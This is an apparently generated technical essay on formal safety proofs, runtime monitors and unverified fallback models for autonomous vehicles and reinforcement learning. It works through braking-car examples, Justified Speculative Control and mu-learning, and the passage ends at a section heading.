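# Unverified fallback models in safety-critical autonomy: when to leave formal guarantees as a last resort

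## What does a formal safety guarantee promise, and on what condition?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. For a car, an aircraft or a robot, the requirement is usually simple, such as never hitting anything. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, and a description with such a proof is called a verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X among the systems that researchers have applied formal verification to.

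A test drive samples a few situations, while a formal safety proof covers every run its model permits, including those nobody thought to test. But when a machine observes something that its verified model rules out, the proof no longer applies, and the software still has to choose a command within a fraction of a second. It could use an unverified model, meaning a description or a learned predictor that nobody has proved safe to act on. An unverified model used because no verified model fits is an unverified fallback. Whether using one is ever a good idea depends on how much of the guarantee the machine has lost by then.

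### Reading the formula

A verified model consists of a controller and equations of motion. The controller lists the commands that the software may issue and the conditions for each. The equations of motion, which control engineers call the plant, give the position and speed that follow. The guarantee has a standard form:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

The formula means that if the machine starts in a state that meets the condition init, every state it reaches meets the condition safe, however many times the controller issues a command and the physics runs until the next one. The star stands for any number of repetitions. The square brackets stand for all possible runs, including every choice the controller leaves open. The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, and a program called KeYmaera X checks the proofs.

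The formula has no time limit. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a highway car stays free of collisions however long the trip lasts. The controller in such a proof is usually a set of permitted actions rather than one particular program, so one proof covers a cautious driving program, a faster one and a neural network, provided each takes only permitted actions.

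The guarantee applies to a real machine only if init holds and ctrl and plant describe that machine. The formula states only the first condition. Platzer illustrates the second with a proved model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file from bouncing-ball to car and runs the proof again, it still succeeds, but this doesn't make any car safer.

### A car that has to stop

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must halt before a fixed point on the track. The same mathematics serves for a car approaching an obstacle. The car is at position x with speed v, and the obstacle is at position e. The software can brake with deceleration B or accelerate at rate A, and it decides at least once every T seconds. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if the car could do so for a whole control step and still stop in time:

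x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

A car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of B = 8 m/s² needs v²/2B = 400/16 = 25 m to stop. If it first accelerates at 2 m/s² for one control step of 0.1 s, it covers 2.01 m, reaches 20.2 m/s, and then needs another 25.5 m to stop. The controller therefore allows acceleration only when at least about 27.5 m remain.

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every pass through the loop. For this car the invariant is x + v²/2B ≤ e, meaning that the present position plus the stopping distance does not reach past the obstacle. Since a stopping distance is never negative, the invariant gives x ≤ e, which is the safety condition. Acceleration preserves the invariant because the test above allows it only when the invariant will still hold. Braking preserves it because the car's position grows at rate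 v while its stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant.

That cancellation works only if the real brakes deliver the deceleration B in the formula. If they deliver some other deceleration b, the sum changes at the rate v(1 − b/B), so it grows whenever b is smaller than B. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 5 m/s². The car accelerates with 27.5 m to go, as the rule allows, then brakes as hard as it can from the next step onwards. It hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even though every line of the proof is still correct.

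The guarantee still holds if the car brakes harder than the formula assumes, so an obvious remedy is to assume a pessimistic deceleration. Prebet and colleagues rely only on a minimum deceleration that their car can always achieve, and assume that the car ahead may brake harder than that. The car must then start braking earlier. If the proof uses 5 m/s² instead of 8, a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking 40 m from the obstacle. The minimum is still an assumption about roads and brakes, and it can fail on ice.

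### Collision-free and already lost

A car can satisfy the safety condition now and be unable to satisfy it a second later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the wall. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety condition now from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep satisfying it forever.

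For the braking car, the safe set is again the invariant. At 20 m/s, its edge lies 25 m from the obstacle. If the car is 24 m away at that speed, a camera would detect nothing wrong, but the car will reach the obstacle at 4 m/s even under full braking, and no software can do better with those two commands. Prebet and colleagues exclude such starting states from their theorem because no controller could guarantee safety from them.

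The safe set depends on the model's assumptions. On the wet road, a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, so the true edge of the safe set is 40 m away. A car at 30 m is inside the safe set defined by the proof but outside the real one, and even if it brakes at once, it will still be moving at 10 m/s when it has covered the 30 m.

### Two monitors

An onboard monitor must therefore compare the model with the world while the car drives. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how to derive such checks from the verified model itself and prove them correct. They point out that checking the safety condition directly would be useless, using the example of a water tank that has already overflowed by the time the check fails.

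A controller monitor tests a proposed command before it takes effect. For the braking car, it accepts "brake" at any time and "accelerate" only if the car passes the 27.5 m test. If a neural network proposes acceleration with 26 m left, the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes instead.

A model monitor tests the last observed change of state. Suppose the car was braking from 20 m/s. After 0.1 s the model allows one result: a speed of 19.2 m/s, 1.96 m further on. If the speedometer shows 19.5 m/s, the brakes have delivered 5 m/s², and no run of the model explains the reading. (Real sensors are noisy, so a usable monitor needs some slack, and with slack come missed alarms and false ones.)

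*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that software can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators, whereas a wrong model shows up only in physical effects that have already happened. In the braking example, the car's readings carry no information about B while it accelerates, so the wet road first contradicts the model when the brakes come on, which may be too late. A run of passed checks therefore doesn't show that the conditions for a safety guarantee are met. Fulton and Platzer's safety theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) assumes that the model describes the environment accurately for every state and every permitted action, including those the machine has not tried yet.

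Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks one control step ahead and intervenes if a disturbance of limited size could make the machine unsafe. This gives the system time to respond, but someone has to specify the limit. Without any limit on how far reality may deviate from the model, they write, "safety guarantees are impossible".

The highway study shows how easily a model and its target can diverge, even in a simulator, which is far more orderly than a road. Prebet and colleagues worked with a simulator and a written specification that were supposed to match. In the simulator's supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 responded to braking by speeding up to 15. In their early experiments, the simulated traffic also diverged enough from the proved model that a full model monitor would have disabled their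 safeguard in most situations. They relaxed the monitor to a check that the current state lies within the invariant, which kept the safeguard running but no longer tested whether the physics matched the model.

### The usual order of trust

Most runtime assurance systems, which supervise a controller during operation, treat the main controller as untrusted. The oldest well-known design, the Simplex architecture, pairs an unverified main controller with a simple trusted backup, and a switch hands control to the backup when the main controller is about to cause trouble. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for factories and defence systems to install new software without a shutdown, even if the new software has bugs.

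*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. The system runs a fast program that nobody can verify, checks its output, and uses the result of a slow, verified program if that output is wrong or late. A vehicle's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, but it is enough to check that a simple backup controller can still handle the state after the command. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can stabilise using control laws from the older 747.

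The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor repeatedly radioed the pilot to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, the US Air Force's account, that the system then returned control to the pilot, and counts this as its fourth rescue of a pilot and aircraft.

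The system continually projects the path of its one recovery manoeuvre, a pull-up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a margin. It starts the pull-up when the projected path meets that margin. This amounts to computing the edge of the safe set in flight, and the result is only as reliable as the map, the position reading and the assumption that the aircraft can fly the pull-up.

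### When the trusted part is the part in error

In the F-16, the doubtful component was the pilot, and the remedy was to switch to something more trustworthy. The braking car's problem is with the trusted backup itself, which is "brake at 8 m/s²". The proof that justified trusting this backup assumed the brakes could deliver that figure. The model monitor has just shown that they give only 5 m/s², and the car has no more trustworthy backup to switch to.

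When the model monitor fails, Mitsch and Platzer still run the backup, which they can prove safe if the deviation from the model has a known limit. Otherwise they offer "best-effort mitigation". Fulton and Platzer's algorithm instead lets the software choose any available action, including those that no proof covers. The choice matters when a better model of the situation would lead to a different command, but it hardly matters with an obstacle straight ahead, since braking hard is sensible whatever the true figure is.

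Before we debate that choice, it helps to know that the machine really is in this predicament, because two others look much like it.

On the wet road, no verified model fits. The car's observed motion contradicts the equations, and a model with weaker brakes would better predict the next second. The car is much better off if it carries several verified models and only some of them fail. Platzer (2019) observes in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that a machine obeying the monitors of all the plausible models at once stays safe as long as one of those models is right. He concedes that if every assumption is completely wrong, "no amount of analysis will make the system safe".

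A car can also have no provably safe action even though its model fits perfectly. For example, a car that slid over a patch of ice might now be back on dry asphalt, doing 20 m/s and 20 m from an obstacle. Its brakes deliver 8 m/s² again and every reading agrees with the equations, which predict an impact at about 9 m/s. The controller monitor in this example would still accept "brake", but the guarantee behind it holds only if the car starts inside the safe set, and the slide left too little distance to stop. In models that attach a test to every command, every command can fail. Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm assumes that this never happens, and in their more general treatment the run ends. An unverified model would do little to help such a car unless it allows an action that the verified model left out, such as steering.

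A speedometer that shows 19.5 m/s when the true speed is 19.2 m/s sets off the same alarm as the wet road, even though the brakes are fine. The distance covered in the two cases differs by 1.5 cm, too little for a typical range sensor to tell them apart. A steady error is more dangerous because it sets off no alarm. If the range sensor always reads 5 m too long, the error cancels when the model monitor compares successive positions, so every check passes and the car begins its last-moment braking 5 m late.

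Replacing the model of the brakes would not fix either fault. Platzer's guarantees hold despite sensor errors only if those errors have a known bound, and he calls finding such bounds "the true challenge". The designers of the F-16 system addressed the problem by ranking doing no harm above preventing collisions. A failed navigation unit could cause the recovery manoeuvre to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Hobbs and colleagues include a requirement that the system must not start a recovery while any subsystem it depends on has failed.

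## Where does the idea of an unverified last resort come from, and how does it work?

The idea grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. After each action, the software observes the result and receives a numerical reward, which is high when things go well. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. This does not require equations of motion, so the software can adapt to surroundings that nobody has modelled. However, it crashes often while it learns, and there is no guarantee that it will ever stop crashing.

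Formal verification has the opposite strengths. The braking car's proof covers every trip, but with 60 m of clear road ahead it permits both braking and accelerating and gives no reason to prefer either. In 2018 Fulton and Platzer combined the two in a method they named Justified Speculative Control. The proof rules out unsafe actions, and the learner finds the best of those that remain. Most of their paper concerns a learner that takes only actions the proof permits. The speculative part, which lets the learner take other actions, takes up two lines of the algorithm.

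### Thirteen lines

Fulton and Platzer present the method in a thirteen-line listing. Line 1 names the inputs, which include the set A of all actions the machine can take, an environment that returns the next state after each action, a function the learner uses to choose an action, and another it uses to learn from the result. The controller monitor (CM) and the model monitor (MM) are also inputs.

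Lines 2 and 3 put the machine in its starting state and record its last action as "do nothing", so that the first check always passes. Line 4 opens a loop that runs until the machine reaches a final state. Lines 5 to 8 hold the whole idea, which in words is:

```
if the model monitor accepts the last step:
    choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts
else:
    choose among all actions in A
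```

Lines 9 to 11 store the current state, carry out the chosen action and pass the result to the learner. The last two lines close the loop. (The listing has a slip. No line ever updates the recorded last action, so a literal reading would compare every later step with "do nothing". The formal definition that follows uses the real previous action.)

That definition packs lines 5 to 8 into one condition. An action u is available in the present state s if

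`CM(u, s) ∨ ¬MM(s_prev, u_prev, s)`

where ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and s_prev and u_prev are the previous state and action. So an action is available if the proof covers it, or if the last observed step contradicted the model. The second half of the condition doesn't mention u at all. Once the model monitor has failed, full braking, full throttle and a sharp turn all pass on equal terms.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, classifies the method as action masking because the learner chooses only from a list that excludes unproved actions. Other methods let the learner propose any action and then replace or adjust unsafe ones. If the model monitor fails, masking stops and the learner can choose any action.

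Platzer's slides for a 2018 talk, *Safe AI for CPS*, illustrate why an unverified last resort might be justified. A car near an obstacle can brake, accelerate or turn, but its model is inaccurate. The slide labels the model's predicted outcome "safe" and the real outcome "crash!". If the car is restricted to actions that were proved safe using the inaccurate model, this may rule out the one turn that would have prevented the crash.

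That is a good reason to stop treating the proof's conclusions as certain, but a weaker reason to ignore them. The model for the car on the wet road was wrong about the braking deceleration by 3 m/s², but it still correctly implied that accelerating towards a nearby obstacle is a bad idea.

Once that car brakes, the model monitor fails, and the algorithm lets the learner brake or accelerate at any distance from the obstacle. Braking was already available, so the car gains only permission to accelerate. This freedom could help only if A contained a useful action that the proof did not cover, such as steering.

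Suppose the learner accelerates. The engine behaves as the model predicts, so the next check passes and the restriction returns, still with the false assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². The condition covers only the most recent step. It doesn't record the earlier model failure or test whether the car is still inside the safe set when the restriction returns.

### A theorem about the other branch

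Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner never reaches an unsafe state, even during training, if the verified model is accurate for every state and every permitted action. The printed theorem omits this condition, but its title refers to "modeled environments" and the surrounding text gives the rest of the condition. The result extends to the finished policy if the designer also provides a fallback policy that is known to be safe.

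The proof assumes that the model is accurate. The model monitor then never fails, so the second half of the availability condition is always false and only CM(u, s) remains. Every step is therefore a permitted command followed by motion that the equations allow, and the verified formula already covers any number of such steps.

Under the theorem's assumption, therefore, the line that frees all actions never runs, and the theorem shows safety only for a machine that never speculates. In their later account of the method, Fulton and Platzer call the speculative branch a best-effort attempt, with no guarantee unless the deviation from the model has a known bound. Krasowski and colleagues set the same limit for the whole field, writing that provably safe reinforcement learning is "not applicable" where no model covers the real system's behaviour. Their survey lists Justified Speculative Control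 among the provably safe methods, but by their own criterion this is right only for the branch that still masks actions.

The argument also requires that the model monitor never raise a false alarm. Fulton and Platzer mention that some automatically derived monitors are conservative, meaning that they can reject a step the model allows. In a Simplex system, a false alarm slightly reduces performance because it brings in the trusted backup. In Justified Speculative Control, it lifts the restriction to proved actions, so a car on a perfectly modelled road could take an unproved one.

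### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance behind another. The following car can open the gap, close it, or hold its speed relative to the leader. The learner used Q-learning, a simple method that fills a table with the expected future reward of each action in each state.

After 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting policy from every starting state, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. They counted the starts that led to a crash, the starts from which the follower lost the leader, and the "steady" starts that led to neither. In one experiment the simulator matched the verified model. In another it moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, which no run of the model explains. These are the counts after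 100,000 steps:

| Simulation and learner | Crash | Fall behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate, ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% disturbances, Justified Speculative Control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% disturbances, ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shorter training runs gave much the same results. With an accurate model, Justified Speculative Control never crashed, as the theorem guarantees. With disturbances, it crashed from 3 starting states after 1,000 training steps and from 7 after 10,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,000 starting states in every setting.

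Every row of the table adds up to 12,848 starting states, while the text gives the crashes as fewer than 10 out of 20,000. The evaluation left out hopeless starts, which may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't connect the two numbers. According to the text, the method also leads to fewer fall-behind states than ordinary learning, but the table shows 12,375 for the method and 2,284 for ordinary learning.

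This second discrepancy matters more because it shows how the car avoided crashing. From 96% of the starting states, it dropped back until it lost the leader. The proof permits this because the verified controller may open the gap at any time and the safety condition doesn't require the car to keep up. Ordinary Q-learning was a weak baseline, crashing from 82% of the starting states after 100,000 steps, slightly more than after 10,000.

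Only the experiment with disturbances bears on the last resort, and it lacks the comparison needed to tell whether speculation helped. Fulton and Platzer compare their method with a learner that has no proof, but not with a car that keeps following the controller monitor, or one that brakes, after the model monitor has failed. The low crash count might come entirely from the steps on which the restriction was in force and from returning to that restriction after speculating.

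The disturbance was also easy to handle because it was brief. It pushed the cars together once, and the equations held again on the next step, so the learner never had to speculate for long. On a wet road, the model is wrong every time the car brakes.

### Rewarding a return to the model

When the model doesn't fit the measurements, the basic algorithm lets the learner act freely but gives it no guidance. Fulton and Platzer therefore tested a variant in which the model monitor, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, computes the distance between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. While the machine speculates, the learner receives more reward the smaller this distance is. This is meant to steer it back to conditions that the model describes, where the proof applies again.

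At disturbance levels of 5, 25 and 50%, the variant reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 3 to 2, from 18 to 16 and from 41 to 34. The first two differences are too small to mean much, since the unmodified method's count at 5% had been 3, 7 or 5 in the earlier experiment depending only on the length of training. The drop from 41 to 34 is more interesting, but it is one pair of counts, with no indication of how much they vary between training runs. Platzer later described these results as showing a graceful recovery, then asked what could prove safety in such cases instead of merely observing recovery.

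On the wet road, the same reward could do harm. The model's prediction is correct when the car accelerates, but it is off by 0.3 m/s after every control step when the car brakes. A learner rewarded only for small errors would therefore learn not to brake. Reducing the error also moves the car away from danger only when the model is accurate in safe places and wrong in dangerous ones.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, came to doubt the idea too. They write that it seems to work when errors are small and intermittent but is "not a particularly principled approach". They would prefer a system that identifies why its predictions failed, builds a corrected model, and derives new control software from that model, along with a new proof.

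Fulton and colleagues explored this with FOSSIL, a program that learns to play the Atari game Road Runner from screen images. It finds the car and the coyote by comparing each image with stored templates, and a monitor blocks moves that would break the safety rules about them. FOSSIL relies on its designers' assumptions about what each move does. A modified version, FOSSIL+, starts with only a list of possible moves and learns their effects by playing. Fulton and colleagues report that FOSSIL+ learned far better restrictions than those based on the designers' assumptions, though they call the experiments exploratory.

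They also tried penalising the learner whenever it proposed a move that the monitor would block. This lowered its performance and didn't steer it away from unsafe states. But Krasowski and colleagues found that a similar penalty helped when they trained learners to balance a pendulum and stabilise a quadrotor. Extra rewards evidently don't affect safety reliably, which is one more reason to prefer a better model.

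Learning a new model takes time, however. A program that learns by playing can lose a few rounds first, but on the wet road about a second and a half passes between the first contradictory reading and the impact. Any proof that comes with the new model also holds only if that model is right, as was true of the old one.

### Several models at once

In *Safe AI for CPS*, the invited paper behind the talk, Fulton and Platzer consider a car that has to park, follow a lane, change lanes and cross junctions, and must recognise which of these situations it is in. They propose an algorithm called model update learning, or µ-learning, which starts with a finite set M of verified models, each with its own controller monitor and model monitor.

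On every pass through the loop, the algorithm removes from M each model whose monitor rejects the last step. The models still in M are the feasible models. The algorithm then offers the learner only the actions that are safe under all of them:

`avail := {a ∈ A : ∀ m ∈ M. m.safe(a)}`

The symbol ∀ means "for every". The learner chooses one of the available actions, the car carries it out, and the loop starts again. Unlike Justified Speculative Control, the listing has no else-branch.

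Suppose the braking car has two models, one for a dry road, where its brakes deliver 8 m/s², and one for a wet road, where they deliver 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the dry-road model allows acceleration only if at least 27.5 m remain, and the wet-road model only if at least 42.8 m remain. The car follows both models, so in practice the 42.8 m limit applies and the car is safe on either road. It then brakes for a tenth of a second and measures its speed. A reading of 19.2 m/s rules out the wet-road model, so the car can use the dry-road limit from then on, while a reading of 19.5 m/s rules out the dry-road model, so the stricter limit stays.

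*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proves that this holds in general if one model in the starting set is accurate. The accurate model never fails its own monitor, so it stays in M for the whole run. Every available action is safe under all the models in M, and therefore under the accurate one.

Under this assumption, whenever the car rules out a model, it knows more about its surroundings and loses a restriction it didn't need. The 2019 paper adds a version of the algorithm that prefers actions likely to rule out a model, so that the car becomes less cautious sooner.

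The drawback is that someone has to think of the right model in advance. For example, a set with models only for 8 and 5 m/s² doesn't cover ice. Feng and colleagues include finite sets of models among the approaches that have limited ways to express what a designer doesn't know.

### Four sentences on the last resort

Fulton and Platzer address this problem in section IV-A of the 2018 paper, under the heading of off-model decision making. They mainly propose enlarging the set beforehand with verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. They then briefly discuss updates that do not preserve the proof, and the idea of the unverified fallback comes from that discussion.

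Once M is empty, they write, the search can widen to any model, "verified or not", that is expected to produce "reasonable behavior". They compare this with the speculative branch of Justified Speculative Control. Switching to an unverified model "should only happen as a last resort", when no available verified model accurately describes what the machine has observed.

Justified Speculative Control lets the learner choose freely, with nothing to replace the proof, while the 2018 passage suggests replacing the failed models with another one. That would at least give the car a basis for choosing between actions. This is the more sensible idea, but it is barely developed, because the passage is four sentences long and leaves out almost everything an engineer would need.

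The passage doesn't specify where the unverified model comes from. A manufacturer might train one in advance, or the car might fit one to its last few readings, and these options carry very different risks. The passage also doesn't explain how to choose among several candidate models. It doesn't define "reasonable behavior", so a designer can't tell whether a candidate meets that standard or whether pulling over would meet it better. It also gives no rule for how long the car may keep using the model, what would end its use, or whom the car should inform.

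The words "verified or not" also cover a possibility that Fulton and Platzer don't develop, which is that a verified model may still be the best guide available after observations have contradicted it. On ice, the 42.8 m rule from the wet-road model no longer guarantees anything, but a car is better off following it than following no rule.

Fulton and Platzer later turned to verification-preserving updates, which were Platzer's answer to the question "When off-model?" on the last slide of the 2018 talk. The 2019 paper on µ-learning works out these updates in detail and repeats the same basic loop. Feng and colleagues, who build on Justified Speculative Control, describe it as a method that permits only provably safe actions, which leaves out the speculative branch. Their own shield replaces a rejected proposal with a fallback action that the proof covers, and its designer must prove that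 such an action always exists.

### What the loop does with no models left

The 2018 passage begins when "we realize" that no verified model fits, but no step in the published loop detects this. What follows is an inference from the listing, not a finding that Fulton and Platzer report.

Suppose the car with two models is on ice, where its brakes slow it at 1 m/s². It is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 15 m ahead. Both models rule out acceleration at that distance, so the car can only brake. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speedometer shows 19.9 m/s. The dry-road model predicted 19.2 m/s and the wet-road model 19.5 m/s, so the loop removes both models, leaving M empty.

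The next line collects the actions that are safe under every model in M. In logic, any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so it is true that every car in an empty car park is red. Programming languages follow the same convention, and Python's built-in function `all` returns True for an empty list. With M empty, the line therefore counts every action in A as safe, including accelerating, whereas before it permitted only braking.

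Once µ-learning has lost its last model, it allows exactly the same actions as Justified Speculative Control does after a failed check, so the loop arguably does what its designers wanted. But Justified Speculative Control has a visible else-branch for this case, where a programmer can attach a warning or a different controller. µ-learning runs the same line of code before and after it loses the last model, and a log of whether each action passed the monitors of all feasible models would show an unbroken series of passes.

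Under the formal definition in the 2019 paper, a run in which the car has no feasible models left still counts as a proper µ-learning process. The definition requires that some action be safe under all feasible models and that the learner choose only such actions. Both requirements hold automatically when no models are feasible.

The safety theorem is still correct. Fulton and Platzer assume that an accurate model is in the starting set, and they prove that such a model never leaves it. So if the set becomes empty, it never contained an accurate model (or a sensor gave a false reading, which the theorem assumes does not happen). Either way, one of the theorem's assumptions was false, so it does not guarantee safety for any part of the run. The steps before the set became empty were still safe if the car started within the conditions of the model that lasted longest, because they all conformed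 to that model and it has its own safety proof, but there is no such argument for the next step.

Each model restricts the car's actions, so eliminating models gives the car more actions to choose from. As long as one of the remaining models is accurate, this growing freedom reflects growing knowledge. Once the last model is eliminated, the car has the most freedom when it is least able to predict what its actions will do. The version of the algorithm that seeks out informative experiments can reach this point sooner, because it prefers actions that eliminate models whether or not any of them is accurate.

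Checking for an empty set before choosing an action would expose the event, and the designer would then have to decide what the car should do about it.

Without such a test, the basic loop can't recover either. It only removes models, so an empty set stays empty until the run ends, and one bad speedometer reading can lift every restriction for the rest of the trip. Justified Speculative Control, by contrast, repeats its check at every step. Fulton and Platzer also describe a variant for journeys with separate tasks, such as crossing a junction and then passing a pedestrian crossing, which restores the full set of models whenever the car completes a task. If all the models failed while the car crossed an icy junction, those same models would restrict it again once it reached the far side.

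## How can a system tell that no verified model fits?

A model monitor compares the model's prediction with a measurement, because it cannot observe the road surface or the brake pads directly. Engineers call the difference the residual. If the braking car's model predicts 19.2 m/s and the speedometer shows 19.5, the residual is 0.3 m/s. The monitor must determine whether that is large enough to reject the model. Someone must also decide what a rejection means, which is harder because quite different faults produce the same residual.

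### One residual, four explanations

The wet road could explain the 0.3 m/s, in which case the physics has changed. The tyres may instead have slipped briefly on a painted line, a disturbance that is already over. The speedometer may have started to read 0.3 m/s too high. Or the model may be too coarse. It assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately, but real brakes need time to build up pressure, and a lag of 37.5 milliseconds (ms) would also give exactly 19.5 m/s after a tenth of a second.

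Each case needs a different response. On the wet road, the car needs 40 m to stop instead of 25. After the painted line, it can continue as before. If the speedometer is faulty, the car needs another source of speed readings. The brake lag adds 0.75 m to every stop from this speed.

One more reading helps only partly. After another tenth of a second of braking, the speedometer shows 19.0 m/s on the wet road and 18.7 m/s in each of the other three cases, so those three remain indistinguishable. A speedometer whose error kept growing would also give the same readings as the wet road. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) therefore treats a large residual as evidence consistent with a mismatch, not as a diagnosis.

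### ModelPlex with noisy sensors

According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data ignore errors in the data and can give falsely confident verdicts, while a tool that tracks those errors with simple intervals is overly pessimistic.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors whose error never exceeds a known bound Δ. Its monitor passes a step if some true value within Δ of the old reading could lead, under the model, to a true value within Δ of the new one. The measured change can therefore differ from the predicted change by up to 2Δ and still pass.

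This tolerance can cause the monitor to miss a serious fault. Suppose the speedometer is accurate to 0.1 m/s and the monitor checks it 50 times a second. Full braking should reduce the speed by 0.16 m/s between checks, but the tolerance is 0.2 m/s. A car whose brakes have failed completely would pass every check if its readings happened to be exact. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n passed checks, the real system may have deviated from the model by up to 2Δ(n + 1). For this car, that is about 10 m/s after one second.

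They therefore add an estimator that carries forward the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far, so small discrepancies add up. With exact readings, the failed brakes contradict the model at the second check, and the wet road does so at the fourth, after 80 ms. In the paper's example, an aircraft tracks an intruder whose speed should be constant. The pairwise check accepts two steps of drift and raises an alarm only when the speed jumps at the third, whereas the estimator detects the drift.

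The accompanying theorems guarantee that the invariant still holds if the monitor is satisfied, the sensors work to specification and the controller allows for their error. They don't cover failed checks, so they don't limit the number of false alarms. The exact test for whether a model explains a step is often too slow to run on board, so Mitsch and Platzer accept any quicker test that implies it. These stricter tests make some monitors conservative.

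In simulations with perfect sensors, the 2018 monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor noise, about 6% of the steps that the water tank monitor passed were real deviations, and it raised false alarms on about 7% of the steps that fitted the model. The train monitor missed no deviations but raised false alarms on about 2% of the steps that fitted the model. The missed deviations are not necessarily dangerous, since the controller has to be safe for every true value within the sensor's error. The false alarms are a practical problem, because a 2% rate at 50 checks a second means about one false alarm every second.

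### Eighteen false alarms an hour

A much better monitor might give a false alarm on one check in 10,000. At 50 checks a second, or 180,000 an hour, it would raise 18 false alarms an hour. In Justified Speculative Control, each one would briefly let the car take any action.

Requiring three failed checks in a row reduces false alarms, but much less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance of three together would be one in a trillion, or about one false alarm in 630 years of continuous driving. But errors often come in bursts, because a slope or a dirty sensor lasts much longer than a few hundredths of a second. Suppose each failed check has an even chance of being followed by another. The 18 failed checks an hour then form about nine bursts, a quarter of which last at least three checks, so the car still gets about two false alarms an hour.

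Waiting for three failures in a row also adds delay. If a real mismatch fails every check, the third failure comes 40 ms after the first, and a car at 20 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time. If noise hides the mismatch half the time, the monitor needs 14 checks on average to see three failures in a row, compared with two to see a single failure. The extra wait is then 240 ms, or 4.8 m of travel.

### Betting against every model at once

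Counting failures discards information, because a reading that barely fails counts as much as one that is far off. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) accumulate the evidence instead. They also test a whole set of models together, which a car needs to do to conclude that none of them fits.

One monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the models at every step. Each bet must have an expected payoff of at most 1 per unit staked under every model in the set. In one example, the models put the chance that a robot moves as intended between 65% and 85%. The monitor multiplies its money by 1.1 when the robot succeeds and by 0.4 when it slips. Even at 85%, the expected payoff is only 0.995, so the gambler can't expect to gain if the models are right. If the true chance is 95%, the money grows to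 20 after about 67 steps on average.

The monitor raises an alarm when its value reaches 20. If reality stays within the set of models, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 20, however long the run. This is a far stronger guarantee than a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 checks, which averages 18 false alarms an hour.

The drawback is slower detection. Kurečka and colleagues simulate a robot on a row of 13 cells, with a wind that its models leave out. A monitor given the wind's effect in advance would need about 130 steps to raise the alarm, or 2.6 seconds at 50 steps a second. One that learns the probabilities for each cell separately needs about 2,100 steps (42 seconds), and one that takes the robot's position into account needs about 350 (7 seconds). The car on the wet road has only about a second and a half. Weak brakes give a much clearer signal than this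 wind, so these times don't apply directly to the car, but detecting a faint mismatch can easily take longer than the time available.

Some mismatches also went undetected in runs of 10,000 steps. Kurečka and colleagues looked at 210,221 runs in which a monitor with access to the ground truth had raised an alarm. Their general-purpose monitor missed the mismatch in 5% of these runs, and two older designs missed it in 15.8% and 21.5%.

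A system can also monitor the certificate used in its safety proof. A certificate is a function whose behaviour implies safety, for instance because its expected value keeps falling. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, check that condition during operation and limit the total chance of a false alarm across all sampling times. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a similar limit over a fixed horizon for certificates that a program has learned. These monitors need not raise an alarm for a modelling error that doesn't affect the certificate.

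### Grading the misfit

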